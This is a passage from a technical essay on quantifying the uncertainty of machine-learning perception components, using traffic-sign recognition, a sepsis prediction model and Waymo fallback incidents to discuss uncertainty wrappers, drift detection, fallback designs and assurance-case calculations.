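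An unusual input may cause no error. A stop sign on a pink house may get a high novelty score because the training set contained nothing similar, yet the recogniser classifies it correctly. Conversely, every error in an ordinary test on representative data occurs within the intended scope, often on images that look normal.

Developers can measure how well a detector's flags coincide with the recogniser's errors by counting both on the same labelled images. Suppose the detector flags 200 of 10,000 images, and the recogniser misreads 10 of these and 20 of the other 9,800. Flagged images are then about 25 times as likely to be misread, so the flag is useful, but two thirds of the errors are on unflagged images. If the images represent the intended scope, developers can add the novelty score to the wrapper's tree as another quality factor, as they can with the softmax score. For inputs from outside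 the scope, the novelty score remains a warning without a guaranteed error rate.

This work does not clearly separate scope from input quality. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) uses fog and blur to simulate data from outside the domain, although fog on German roads would normally be a quality factor. A car that had a quality factor for fog and also treated SCUE as a scope estimate could count the same fog twice.

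SCUE also estimates the share of wrong answers in a batch, whereas the framework needs the probability that the car is outside its scope. The estimate is an average from a fitted curve and has no confidence level, so an estimate of 0 is not evidence that a recogniser meets a target of 0.2%, especially as one mistake in a batch of 50 is already 2%.

Despite these weaknesses, developers have used the approach in several fields. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists uses in robotics and in drone inspection of wind turbine blades. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

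### When the world changes

A car can end up outside its intended scope without travelling anywhere new, because its surroundings can change. In 2017, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs. These changes illustrate three kinds of concept drift, some of which are easier to detect than others.

A new sign looks different from anything in the reference data, so a novelty detector has a reasonable chance of detecting it. A window test has little chance, because if one sign in 500 is of the new type, only about 10% of windows with 50 different signs will contain one, and that single image can change *D* by at most 0.02. How easy a changed sign is to detect depends on how much of its design is different. A withdrawn sign that is still standing looks the same as before, so the recogniser gives the same answer, which is now wrong because the rule no longer applies.

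Detectors that use only inputs can pick up a change in P(*x*), the distribution of images, but not a change in P(*y* | *x*), the right answer for a given image, unless the images change too. They can also raise false alarms, because P(*x*) changes every winter while the meaning of the signs stays the same. Kläs and colleagues add that new types of building and road user gradually change the scenes in which a car has to find stop signs.

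With labels, developers can measure the error rate directly. Suppose a carmaker has people check 2,000 approaches to stop signs each month, and the recogniser has been missing 0.1% of them. The carmaker expects two misses a month and decides to investigate if it finds seven or more. If the miss rate stays at 0.1%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 0.5% of months. If the rate rises to 0.4%, the check has a 69% chance of detecting the change in a given month, and at 1% it is almost certain to do so.

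Labels cost money and arrive late, so it makes sense to combine the two approaches. Input monitoring can show which images people should check first, such as those with unusual scores. The team also needs to check a random sample of the remaining images, or it will miss withdrawn signs that look familiar. For some changes, the cheapest check is to read the official announcements of new traffic signs and update the dates in the specification.

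Kläs distinguishes *passive* methods, which detect drift, from *active* ones, which adapt the model. Developers can retrain the model on newer data or combine several models trained on data from different periods. After either change, the team has to repeat the tests and the calibration.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse at a new site. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells the model and developed it on data from three health systems from 2013 to 2015. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019.

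Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC here is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. In Michigan, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

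Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients, which is another reason to include the definition of failure in the scope. A boundary check would have shown that the hospital and the years lay outside the development data, but not how far accuracy would fall. A distance test on blood pressure, temperature and laboratory values could have shown that the patients differed, but it could not have detected a difference in definition.

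This check is easier in hospitals than in cars, because doctors usually establish within days whether a patient had sepsis. A hospital can therefore run a sepsis model silently and compare its alerts with the diagnoses before staff act on any alerts. If the model had detected 33 of the first 100 patients with sepsis, the upper limit on its detection rate would have been about 42% at 95% confidence.

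## Combining the estimates and deciding how the system responds

For each image, the car has two estimates: the probability *u* that the recogniser is wrong if the car is within its scope, and the probability *s* that the car is outside it. The software that drives the car needs a single number and a plan for when that number is too high.

### One probability for one image

An output can be wrong inside the scope or outside it, so

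P(wrong) = P(wrong | inside) × (1 − *s*) + P(wrong | outside) × *s*.

The first conditional probability is *u*. Nobody can measure the second, so the wrapper sets it to 1, the highest possible value. This gives

P(wrong) ≤ *u*(1 − *s*) + *s* = 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*).

The formula doesn't require errors and scope to be independent, because *u* is conditional on being inside the scope. The result rises with both *u* and *s*, so developers can use upper bounds for both.

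Suppose the recogniser gets 0.5% of clean images wrong and 3% of images as rainy as the current one, and there is a 1% chance that the car is outside its scope. The total uncertainty is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.0397, or 3.97%. Model fit accounts for 0.5 percentage points, input quality for 2.5 and scope for the remaining 0.97. Scope adds slightly less than one point because the 3% error rate already covers some of the out-of-scope cases.

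The value of *u* must apply to images that produce this value of *s*. If *s* comes from a novelty detector, unusual-looking images within the scope may be harder to recognise than the average image in their group. If the recogniser gets 8% of those wrong instead of 3%, the total is 1 − 0.92 × 0.99 = 8.9%, more than twice the figure calculated with 3%. Developers can avoid this underestimate by also giving the novelty score to the decision tree as a quality factor.

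### What the worst-case assumption costs

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* assumes in a footnote that outputs from outside the scope are never correct. This is safe for a single output, but it means the total uncertainty can never fall below *s*. If *s* is 1%, even a perfect recogniser would have an uncertainty of 1%.

The formula's overestimate is proportionally largest for clean images. If the recogniser is right 95% of the time outside its scope, the true probability of error on the rainy image is 3.02%, compared with the calculated 3.97%. On a clean image it is 0.55%, compared with the calculated 1.5%.

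An uncertainty of 100% means that nobody knows whether the answer is wrong. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, distinguish this from a failure probability of 100%, which means that failure is certain. A car in France should therefore ignore the recogniser's answer instead of assuming the opposite.

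The formula covers one output at a time, but out-of-scope use usually affects several in a row. An average *s* of 1% could mean that one image in a hundred is out of scope, or that one journey in a hundred is entirely abroad. In the second case, the recogniser may be wrong about every sign for an hour.

### How much confidence the total deserves

If the bound on *u* holds with 99.9% confidence and the bound on *s* with 99%, the total holds with at least 98.9% confidence, because the chance that at least one bound is too low is at most 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%, even if the two estimates are related.

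However, *s* seldom comes with a confidence level in this sense. Kläs and colleagues note that developers usually cannot derive the probability of out-of-scope use from statistics alone, and they ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. This is sensible, but an expert's 99.9% is a judgement that nobody has tested by repeating the estimate a thousand times and counting how often it was too low. If *s* contributes a quarter of the total, as in the rainy example, confidence in the total also depends on that judgement.

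A GPS check is easier to defend than a novelty detector because engineers can measure the receiver's errors. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for novelty detectors. Developers can estimate the false alarm rate from a representative sample of data from inside the scope, but they don't have the representative sample from outside it that they would need to estimate the detection rate.

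The missing figure strongly affects *s*. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 images came from outside the scope, and the detector flagged 95 of them, along with 1% of the rest. An image without a flag then has an *s* of about 0.005%. If the detector flags only half of the out-of-scope images, *s* is about 0.05%, ten times as high. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but find it questionable to use them in a quantitative argument. A cautious wrapper could raise *s* when an image is flagged but not lower it below the experts' estimate when there is no flag.

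### Combining successive images

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, the study with ten images per sign, cut the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% by majority vote. After each image, the software picks the sign that the recogniser has reported most often so far. If two signs are tied, it picks the more recent one, so voting changes nothing until the third image. By the tenth image, the error rate was 3.69%. Part of that fall comes from the sign growing larger in the picture as the car gets closer, rather than from voting.

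The voted answer needs its own uncertainty estimate. One obvious rule is to multiply the uncertainties of the individual images:

*u* = *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ.

Multiplying the uncertainties of three images at 10% each gives 0.1%, the probability that all three answers are wrong if their errors are unrelated. But two wrong answers are enough to win the vote if they agree. If the errors are unrelated and wrong answers always agree, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the errors share a cause, such as dirt on the sign, it can be wrong 10% of the time. Shared causes were common in the study, where most simulated defects stayed the same throughout a series and only motion blur and artificial backlight could vary.

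The researchers also tried the lowest and the highest uncertainty in the series. All results below are for the voted answers. A constant estimate equal to the error rate would have a Brier score of 0.0526 (lower is better).

| Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Product of all images | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
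| Highest in the series | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest in the series | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Time-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0 |

The product had a slightly better Brier score than the current image alone, but its overconfidence was more than a hundred times as high. Multiplication creates many distinct values, which can inflate both unreliability and overconfidence, as with the soft trees. The finding still holds, because the product was also overconfident in almost every group when the researchers sorted the estimates into tenths.

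Taking the lowest uncertainty has a different flaw, because it may belong to an answer that lost the vote. Suppose nine blurred images suggest a 50 sign, each with an uncertainty of 10%, and one sharp image shows an 80 with an uncertainty of 0.7%. The vote picks the 50, but the rule gives it the 0.7% uncertainty from the image that contradicts it.

Using the highest uncertainty among the images as the estimate for their vote was so cautious that it scored worse than a constant estimate. Even this rule doesn't strictly guarantee a limit on the vote's error rate. If errors always occurred in exactly two of three images, and each pair was wrong equally often, every image could be wrong 10% of the time and the vote 15%. This pattern is unlikely on a road, but it shows that a bound on each image's error rate may not hold for the vote.

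With the time-aware wrapper, developers don't have to choose a formula. The wrapper gives the tree four more inputs from the stored answers: the agreement and summed certainty mentioned earlier, the number of images so far, and the number of different answers. Because developers count how often the *voted* answer is wrong in each group, the counts include any dependence between successive errors. Agreement alone lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, and adding the summed certainty lowered it to the final 0.0356. The number of images did not help on its own.

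This requires software that recognises when a new sign comes into view and clears the stored answers. If it mistakes an 80 sign for the 50 sign before it, ten old answers will outvote the first nine correct new ones. Because the old answers largely agree, the wrapper may also give the wrong limit a low uncertainty estimate.

Voting can't reduce *s* either. The researchers kept all their data within the scope and left out the scope compliance model, but the software in a car has to include it. If *s* is 1% for each of three images and the software multiplies the three total uncertainties, the calculated risk of being outside the scope nearly disappears, even though a car outside the scope, for example in France, is outside it for all three images. Developers should therefore estimate *u* for the voted answer first and then combine it with *s* once.

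### What the 99.9% depends on

The time-aware wrapper's lowest bound was 0.72% and applied to 65.9% of the test cases. This was less than half the single-image wrapper's lowest bound and applied to nearly twice the share of cases. However, the calibration set contained images of only 392 physical signs, and a bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence needs at least 956 independent cases even if the recogniser makes no mistakes.

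The augmented copies of each sign add information about bad conditions but none about signs at other angles or in front of other backgrounds. Given the group's approximate size, its observed error rate was probably about 0.62%. If errors on copies of the same sign have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size falls below 4,000 images, and the bound rises to about 1.1%.

The researchers tested the wrapper on another 392 series and found no overconfidence, meaning that no group's observed error rate was above its bound. This makes it unlikely that the 0.72% is badly wrong for this kind of data. It does not establish 99.9% confidence, particularly since the test images came from the same benchmark and the same simulation of bad weather.

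The researchers could check the effect of the copies without collecting new data. They could draw 392 series at random from the calibration set, allowing repeats and keeping all copies of each series together, and then recalculate the group's error rate. Repeating this several thousand times would show how much the rate depends on which signs are in the set. Estimating a 99.9% limit from 392 signs would still be difficult, and a 95% limit might be easier to justify.

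### Replacing an uncertain value with a safer one

Once the car has an uncertainty estimate, it can overrule the model. Groß and colleagues propose four designs for this and illustrate them with a truck that follows another truck. The follower needs an estimate of how well the leader's tyres grip the road. On a slippery road the leader can't brake hard, so the follower can drive closer. The dangerous mistake is to underestimate the grip, because the leader may then stop sooner than predicted.

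An *uncertainty supervisor* receives one value and its uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor replaces the value with a worst-case default, here a friction coefficient of 1.1. A *safety margin selector* receives the uncertainty for every possible value and picks the least conservative value that stays within the limit. Suppose the model predicts a friction coefficient of 0.80 with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.02, and the acceptable uncertainty is 10⁻⁵. The selector uses 0.80 + 4.26 × 0.02 ≈ 0.885. At 70 km/h, the lead vehicle's calculated braking distance is about 21.8 metres with this value and 17.5 metres with the default, so the following vehicle can drive about 4 metres closer than it could with the default.

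The other two designs are adaptive versions, whose limit depends on the situation. In the simulation, Groß and colleagues accepted an uncertainty of 10⁻⁵ when a driver was supervising the truck and 10⁻⁶ otherwise. They assumed supervision half the time, speeds of 60 to 80 km/h and a year of mostly dry days.

| Method | Average safe distance, 0.1 s reaction time | Average safe distance, 0.8 s reaction time |
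|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty estimate for all conditions | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best design shortened the distance by 4.3 metres in both cases, or 29% of the shorter distance and 13% of the longer one. Giving the selector a full distribution instead of a single value saved about 2 metres. Adapting the limit to the situation saved only about 0.3 metres, although Groß and colleagues stress its benefit.

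These savings are based on assumed distributions, not measurements on trucks. At a limit of 10⁻⁶, they depend on the extreme tail of a normal curve. Developers would need about 6.9 million cases without a failure to confirm an uncertainty that low by counting, at 99.9% confidence. A wrapper whose lowest bound is 0.72% could never meet such a limit, so a supervisor would replace every value it received. The designs are sound, but the simulation provides little evidence of how much a team with ordinary calibration data would gain.

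The higher limit under supervision also needs a justification, because accepting ten times as much uncertainty is reasonable only if the driver catches about nine in ten of the resulting failures. Almost any danger looks rare if the situation is defined narrowly enough, and Groß and colleagues cite a related warning in ISO 26262 that developers must not divide driving situations so finely that the safety requirements become inappropriately weak.

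An uncertainty limit is harder to apply when the system uses several uncertain values. If two values share a total limit of 10⁻⁵ equally, the supervisor will replace a value whose uncertainty is 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ even if the other's is only 0.1 × 10⁻⁵. Groß and colleagues suggest calculating the uncertainty of the final result, the safe distance, and applying the limit to that. This leaves less of the limit unused, but the developers must know how the errors combine, and the dependence between different models and between successive moments remains an open problem in their work.

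The same designs suit some traffic signs. Suppose the calibrated probabilities for a speed limit are 96% for 80 km/h, 3.5% for 50 and 0.5% for 30, and the probability of exceeding the true limit must be at most 1%. A supervisor would reject 80 km/h, because the true limit has a 4% chance of being lower, and fall back on the default of 30. A selector would choose 50, because the chance that the true limit is below 50 is only 0.5%. On a fast road, this is probably also safer than slowing suddenly to 30 in front of a lorry.

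### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* design replaces the whole controller instead of one value. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described it in 1996. A complex controller, which may contain a learned model, normally runs the system. A simpler, verified controller is the backup, and a decision module switches to it while the backup can still bring the system to a safe state.

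The last clause sets a deadline for the decision. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 31 metres to stop. If the system is still too uncertain about a stop sign at that distance, the decision module has to start braking, because a better image at 20 metres would come too late for the car to stop in time, however likely that image is to resolve the uncertainty.

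To apply this rule, the module needs the junction's position. If that position comes from the same camera, a camera fault could give both controllers wrong information. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes this circularity in designs that overwrite uncertain values, where engineers need trustworthy perception to confirm quantities that themselves come from perception. A map and GPS could independently supply the position of a known junction, but not that of a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

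### Matching the response to the source

Two images can have the same total uncertainty but require different responses. If heavy rain causes a 4% uncertainty, the car can slow down and take another picture from closer up. If the 4% comes from uncertainty about the car's position near the border, a better GPS reading would help, but more pictures of the sign would not.

| Main source | What may help immediately | What developers can do later |
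|---|---|---|
| Model fit | Check a map or another model with different weaknesses | Collect more training data or change the model |
| Input quality | Slow down, clean the lens, or use a sensor that the defect doesn't affect | Train on poor images or improve the camera |
| Scope compliance | Discard the output and use a function tested for this setting, or hand over or stop | Test the new setting, or bar the system from it |

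The long-term remedies address the causes in Kläs's overview, such as too little training data or a model that is too simple. The immediate remedies rely on a second source of information and can fail if that source has the same problem. Fog affects two cameras in much the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Radar works better in fog but can't detect what is printed on a sign.

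Farhad and colleagues suggest operator intervention as one response to an alarm, but handing over takes time. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 56 metres while their 120-frame window fills, and another 111 metres if the operator needs eight seconds to understand the situation. This delay may be acceptable when a camera is slowly getting dirty, but it is far too long when the system has missed a stop sign.

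### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold prevents more failures but causes more needless interventions. For example, the car might slow down and check its map when the recogniser reports no stop sign but the uncertainty is above the threshold. The earlier tree gave miss rates for approaches with a stop sign. On the road, the presence of a sign is uncertain, so developers also need to know how many junctions have none.

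We assume that one junction in ten has a stop sign for the car's lane and that the recogniser never reports a sign that isn't there. The 20,000 approaches in the earlier table then correspond to 200,000 junctions.

| Conditions | Missed signs | Junctions without a sign | Needless slowdowns per missed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 mm of rain, night | 15 | 2,700 | 180 |
| More than 2 mm of rain, day | 18 | 10,800 | 600 |
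| Up to 2 mm of rain, dirty lens | 25 | 22,500 | 900 |
| Up to 2 mm of rain, clean lens | 16 | 144,000 | 9,000 |

Let *q* be the probability that a report of "no stop sign" is wrong, *M* the cost of a missed sign and *N* the cost of a needless slowdown. Slowing down is worthwhile if *q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *N*, or

*q* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

If a team decides that one missed sign is as bad as 700 needless slowdowns, the threshold is 1/701, or about 0.14%. On wet days *q* is 18/10,818 ≈ 0.17%, and with a dirty lens in dry weather it is 0.11%. The car should therefore slow down in more than 2 mm of rain, by day or night, and otherwise carry on. If slowing down always prevents the failure, the number of missed signs falls from 74 to 41, and the car slows needlessly at 7.5% of junctions without a stop sign.

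The assumption that slowing down always prevents a failure is optimistic. If it prevents only two thirds of the failures, the car makes 900 needless slowdowns for each failure prevented on a wet day instead of 600, and only wet nights still justify slowing down. Using upper bounds instead of observed rates justifies slowing down in more conditions. The upper bound of 1.8% for a dirty lens corresponds to 45 missed signs, or 500 needless slowdowns for each, so the car would slow down for a dirty lens as well.

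Teams will disagree about the figure of 700, and a company that pays for delays but not for all the harm from accidents may set it too low. A fixed safety target limits the effect of that choice. In the example, 41 missed signs in 20,000 is a rate of 0.205%, slightly above a target of 0.2%, so the team would have to slow the car for dirty lenses too, whatever the delay costs.

A single threshold can also make the car jerky. If rain hovered around 2 mm per hour, the car would move back and forth between two groups, braking and speeding up each time. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, so that the car slows down above the higher one and resumes its normal speed only after the uncertainty has stayed below the lower one for a while.

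### When fallbacks fail on the road

When many driverless cars ask for help at once, the answers can be delayed, as happened to Waymo's taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the blackout caused a spike in requests, which delayed the answers and left cars standing at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later.

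The company could not have foreseen this from an average request rate. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes half a minute to handle. On average, five workers are busy. If a blackout makes every car request help once every five minutes, the company needs 100 workers. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations for such emergencies.

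Stopping is also only a temporary solution. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of battery in holiday traffic. A stationary car still needs power, and it may block an ambulance or the car behind it. A driverless truck stopped on the hard shoulder is also dangerous because there is no driver to place warning triangles behind it. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that US regulators now let operators of these trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The president of a truck drivers' association objected that this relaxes safety standards.

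A fallback only helps if the car triggers it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Three of them entered a closed section of US Route 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A passenger in an earlier incident said that his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. The reports don't include the software's uncertainty estimates, if it made any, so it is unclear whether the estimate was too low or the response was wrong.

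Waymo had already paused freeway rides after incidents in the spring and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, but the problem returned after the company made corrections. The regulator responded by narrowing the permitted scope until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled the cars again to update their software for closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic.

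## Building and judging the safety argument

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system has a property such as acceptable safety. Engineers usually draw it as a tree with the main claim at the top, for example that a car stops reliably enough at stop signs. Narrower claims below it together imply the main claim, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. The format suits learned components because there is no established checklist of measures that make such a component safe enough.

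### Two criteria for acceptable risk

The top claim means little until someone specifies how much risk is acceptable. Kläs and colleagues use two criteria for acceptable risk and give each its own branch of the argument tree.

One branch of the safety argument is that failures stay below a numerical limit. Under *minimum endogenous mortality*, a new machine may add only a negligible amount to the risk of death people already face. Under a *positive risk balance*, self-driving cars must cause fewer crashes than human drivers. The second criterion usually permits more failures than the first, because human drivers crash fairly often.

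In the other branch, developers argue that risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). To meet this standard, they have to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than its reduction in risk justifies.

Either criterion alone can give a bad answer. A recogniser that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost, and still be too dangerous. The numerical limit, on the other hand, may be too easy to meet. If a car gives drivers a warning that no earlier car gave, even an unreliable one is better than none, so the acceptable failure rate may be high. Developers who only had to meet that limit could stop work even if another week would halve the failures.

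The branches also need different evidence. A log showing that the last three batches of training images barely reduced the miss rate supports the ALARP claim. It doesn't show that the recogniser meets its numerical limit, because the developers used those results to improve the model. A final test on fresh images can show that the recogniser meets the limit, but not whether the developers could reasonably have done more.

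### Deriving a target for the component

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets a target failure rate for functions that run continuously and a target failure probability per demand for functions that act when needed. Stopping at a stop sign is a function of the second kind, and each sign is one demand. The standard applies these targets to random hardware faults. A recogniser's failures are systematic, but it can also have such a target because the images a car encounters are random.

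Engineers use *fault tree analysis* to relate the safety of the whole car to that of the recogniser. The analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Dong and colleagues use this method in their assurance case template and describe this step as non-trivial.

Suppose a car may drive through at most one stop sign in 50,000. It has a recogniser and a map, and it fails to stop only if the recogniser misses the sign and the map lacks it. If the map lacks 1% of stop signs and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the recogniser may miss up to 0.2% of stop signs, since 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002. However, temporary signs at roadworks are often absent from maps and may also be harder to recognise. If the map lacks 10% of the signs that the recogniser misses, a car whose recogniser just meets the 0.2% target will drive through one stop sign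 in 5,000, ten times the limit.

### The stop-sign calculation

Kläs and colleagues start from their limit of 0.002 on the probability of missing a stop sign without a warning, at 99.99% confidence. Testing gives an upper bound, *f*, on the miss rate within the scope. If nothing else can go wrong, the requirement is *f* ≤ 0.002, which permits fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs. The observed miss rate must therefore be below about 0.15%, which leaves a margin below the 0.2% limit to allow for chance.

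Next comes use outside the scope. Let *s* be the share of stop signs that the cars will meet outside it, where Kläs and colleagues assume that the recogniser always fails. The requirement becomes

*f*(1 − *s*) + *s* ≤ 0.002.

With *s* = 0.0005, this gives *f* ≤ 0.0015 / 0.9995 ≈ 0.0015, and the recogniser must miss fewer than 106 signs in the same test. Out-of-scope use affects only one sign in 2,000, but it reduces the number of permitted misses by 43.

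Warnings win some of this back. Let *d* be a lower bound on the share of misses within the scope that a runtime monitor, such as an uncertainty wrapper, flags as doubtful. Then

*f*(1 − *s* − *d*) + *s* ≤ 0.002.

Strictly, the factor should be (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), but the difference is too small to matter here. In the example of Kläs and colleagues, the monitor flags 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is only about 30%. The permitted test rate rises to 0.0015 / 0.6995 ≈ 0.0021.

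The example is flawed because a recogniser that misses 200 of 100,000 signs has an upper bound of about 0.0026 and fails the test even with the relaxed limit. A recogniser with about 155 misses would just pass if the monitor flagged the same share of them.

The car can also detect some out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of such use happens abroad and that a GPS check catches 99% of those cases, or 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. This reduces the out-of-scope term from 0.0005 to 0.0005 × 0.505 ≈ 0.00025, and the permitted test rate rises to about 0.0025.

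Finally, some of the labels in the test data are wrong. Let *m* be the probability of a wrong label. In the worst case every wrong label hides a miss, so the true bound on the miss rate is the measured one plus *m*. Kläs and colleagues use *m* = 0.001. The binomial formula converts each permitted rate into a number of misses:

| Included in the calculation | Permitted test rate | Misses in 100,000 must be fewer than | Permitted rate with 0.1% wrong labels | Misses must then be fewer than |
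|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Also warnings about doubtful outputs | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| Also a GPS check | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

Wrong labels make the largest difference. Without warnings or GPS, they account for half of the 0.2% target, and out-of-scope use accounts for another quarter. The last quarter covers the recogniser's measured failures, but half of that is an allowance for chance, so only about 25 misses are allowed.

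For a recogniser that just passes, the 0.2% limit consists of roughly 0.074% for misses seen in the test, 0.031% for chance, 0.070% for wrong labels and 0.025% for undetected use outside the scope. A larger test would reduce only the allowance for chance, so this team would gain more from checking labels than from photographing more signs.

The warning term counts a flagged miss as harmless, which is true only if the rest of the car responds in time. It also does not account for false warnings, so a monitor that flags every image would get a perfect score even though the car would slow down at every junction.

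### Finding wrong labels and counting the rest

The assumption that every wrong label hides a miss can plausibly hold. Suppose the test drives recorded 100,100 stop signs and the annotators overlooked 100 that were overgrown with leaves, so those images never entered the set of stop-sign images. If the recogniser overlooks the same signs, the test leaves out 100 failures, and adding 0.001 to the measured rate is about right.

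Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating *m* from how well several annotators agree. This works if their mistakes are unrelated. If two people each mislabel 1% of images independently, they will both be wrong on only 0.01%. But if half of each person's mistakes are on the same hard images, they will both be wrong on about 0.5%, five times the rate in the example, and comparing their labels will not reveal these errors.

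Rechecking random images is also a poor way to find overlooked stop signs. If the 100 overgrown signs are among 9.9 million images labelled as having no stop sign, a random check of 9,206 labels will probably include none of them. A better method is to take a road authority's list of stop signs, pull up the images recorded at those places and count how often the annotators overlooked the sign. If they overlooked none of 9,206 different signs, the team could claim *m* ≤ 0.001 at 99.99% confidence.

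Most of this work falls to data scientists, who rarely know the software that safety engineers use for assurance cases. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues therefore built a framework, pyAC, from tools that data scientists use every day (*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, 2023). It runs in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and results. One notebook describes a claim, such as that the test labels are correct, and links to possible measures. Each measure links to "blueprints", which give step-by-step instructions with code. The notebook records which versions of the data and the model the team used, so that an assessor can rerun the analysis.

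The example from Jöckel and colleagues uses *confident learning*, a method that compares each label with the probabilities a model assigns to the possible labels. The method lists suspicious labels, which people then check and correct. This supports the ALARP branch of the assurance case by reducing the number of wrong labels. It cannot supply *m*, because an overgrown sign that both the annotator and the model overlook will not appear on the list. Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the procedure but do not report how many wrong labels it found.

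Correcting labels can also bias the test. If a team rechecks only the images that the recogniser appears to have missed, some of those misses will turn out to be labelling mistakes, and the measured miss rate can only fall. The team also has to recheck images that the recogniser appears to have got right.

### Weak points in the sum

The value of *s* is the easiest to challenge, because it usually depends partly on expert judgement. If the experts estimate 0.0005 and the true value is 0.001, a recogniser that barely passed the test with *f* = 0.0015 has a total failure probability of about 0.0025. The test's 99.99% confidence level does not account for errors in *s*.

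One reply is to work backwards and calculate how large *s* could be before the claim fails. For a recogniser with *f* = 0.0012, the limit is (0.002 − 0.0012) / (1 − 0.0012) ≈ 0.0008. An assessor may find it easier to judge whether *s* is below 0.0008 than to accept a precise estimate of it. Kläs and colleagues also let *s* grow over time, as signs and streets change. If it starts at 0.0002 and rises by 0.0003 a year, this claim expires after two years unless the developers test again.

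The terms can also depend on each other. The formula reduces the effect of wrong labels by 30% on the assumption that the monitor warns about hidden misses as often as about visible ones. Nobody has measured this, because hidden misses are not in the sample used to estimate *d*. A wrapper that checks only rain, darkness and dirt will give no warning about an overgrown sign in dry weather. If the monitor catches none of the hidden misses, the permitted test rate in the last row falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011, and the number of misses allowed falls from 106 to about 70.

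The chances of error in the separate figures add up too. To keep 99.99% confidence in a total that combines four figures, the developers would need about 99.9975% confidence in each.

The basic approach still holds despite these objections, because leaving *s* or *m* out of the argument would in effect set them to zero. But Kläs and colleagues presented the calculation with invented figures and planned to try it on real applications later.

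### Doubt about the argument itself

A total of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence does not include the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the test images do not represent German roads, and that the miss rate would then be 2%. If the rate is otherwise 0.2%, the assessor should expect a miss rate of 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.29%. Further tests on the same kind of images would not reduce the 5% chance.

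Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, offer a way to describe such doubt. They adapt four levels of uncertainty from Sheila Dow, an economist:

| Level | What is uncertain | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether the next car meets a sign it will miss |
| 2 | The estimate of a probability | How far the test result may lie from the true miss rate |
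| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether the images include enough roadworks |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the problem's structure | Whether something nobody has thought of causes misses |

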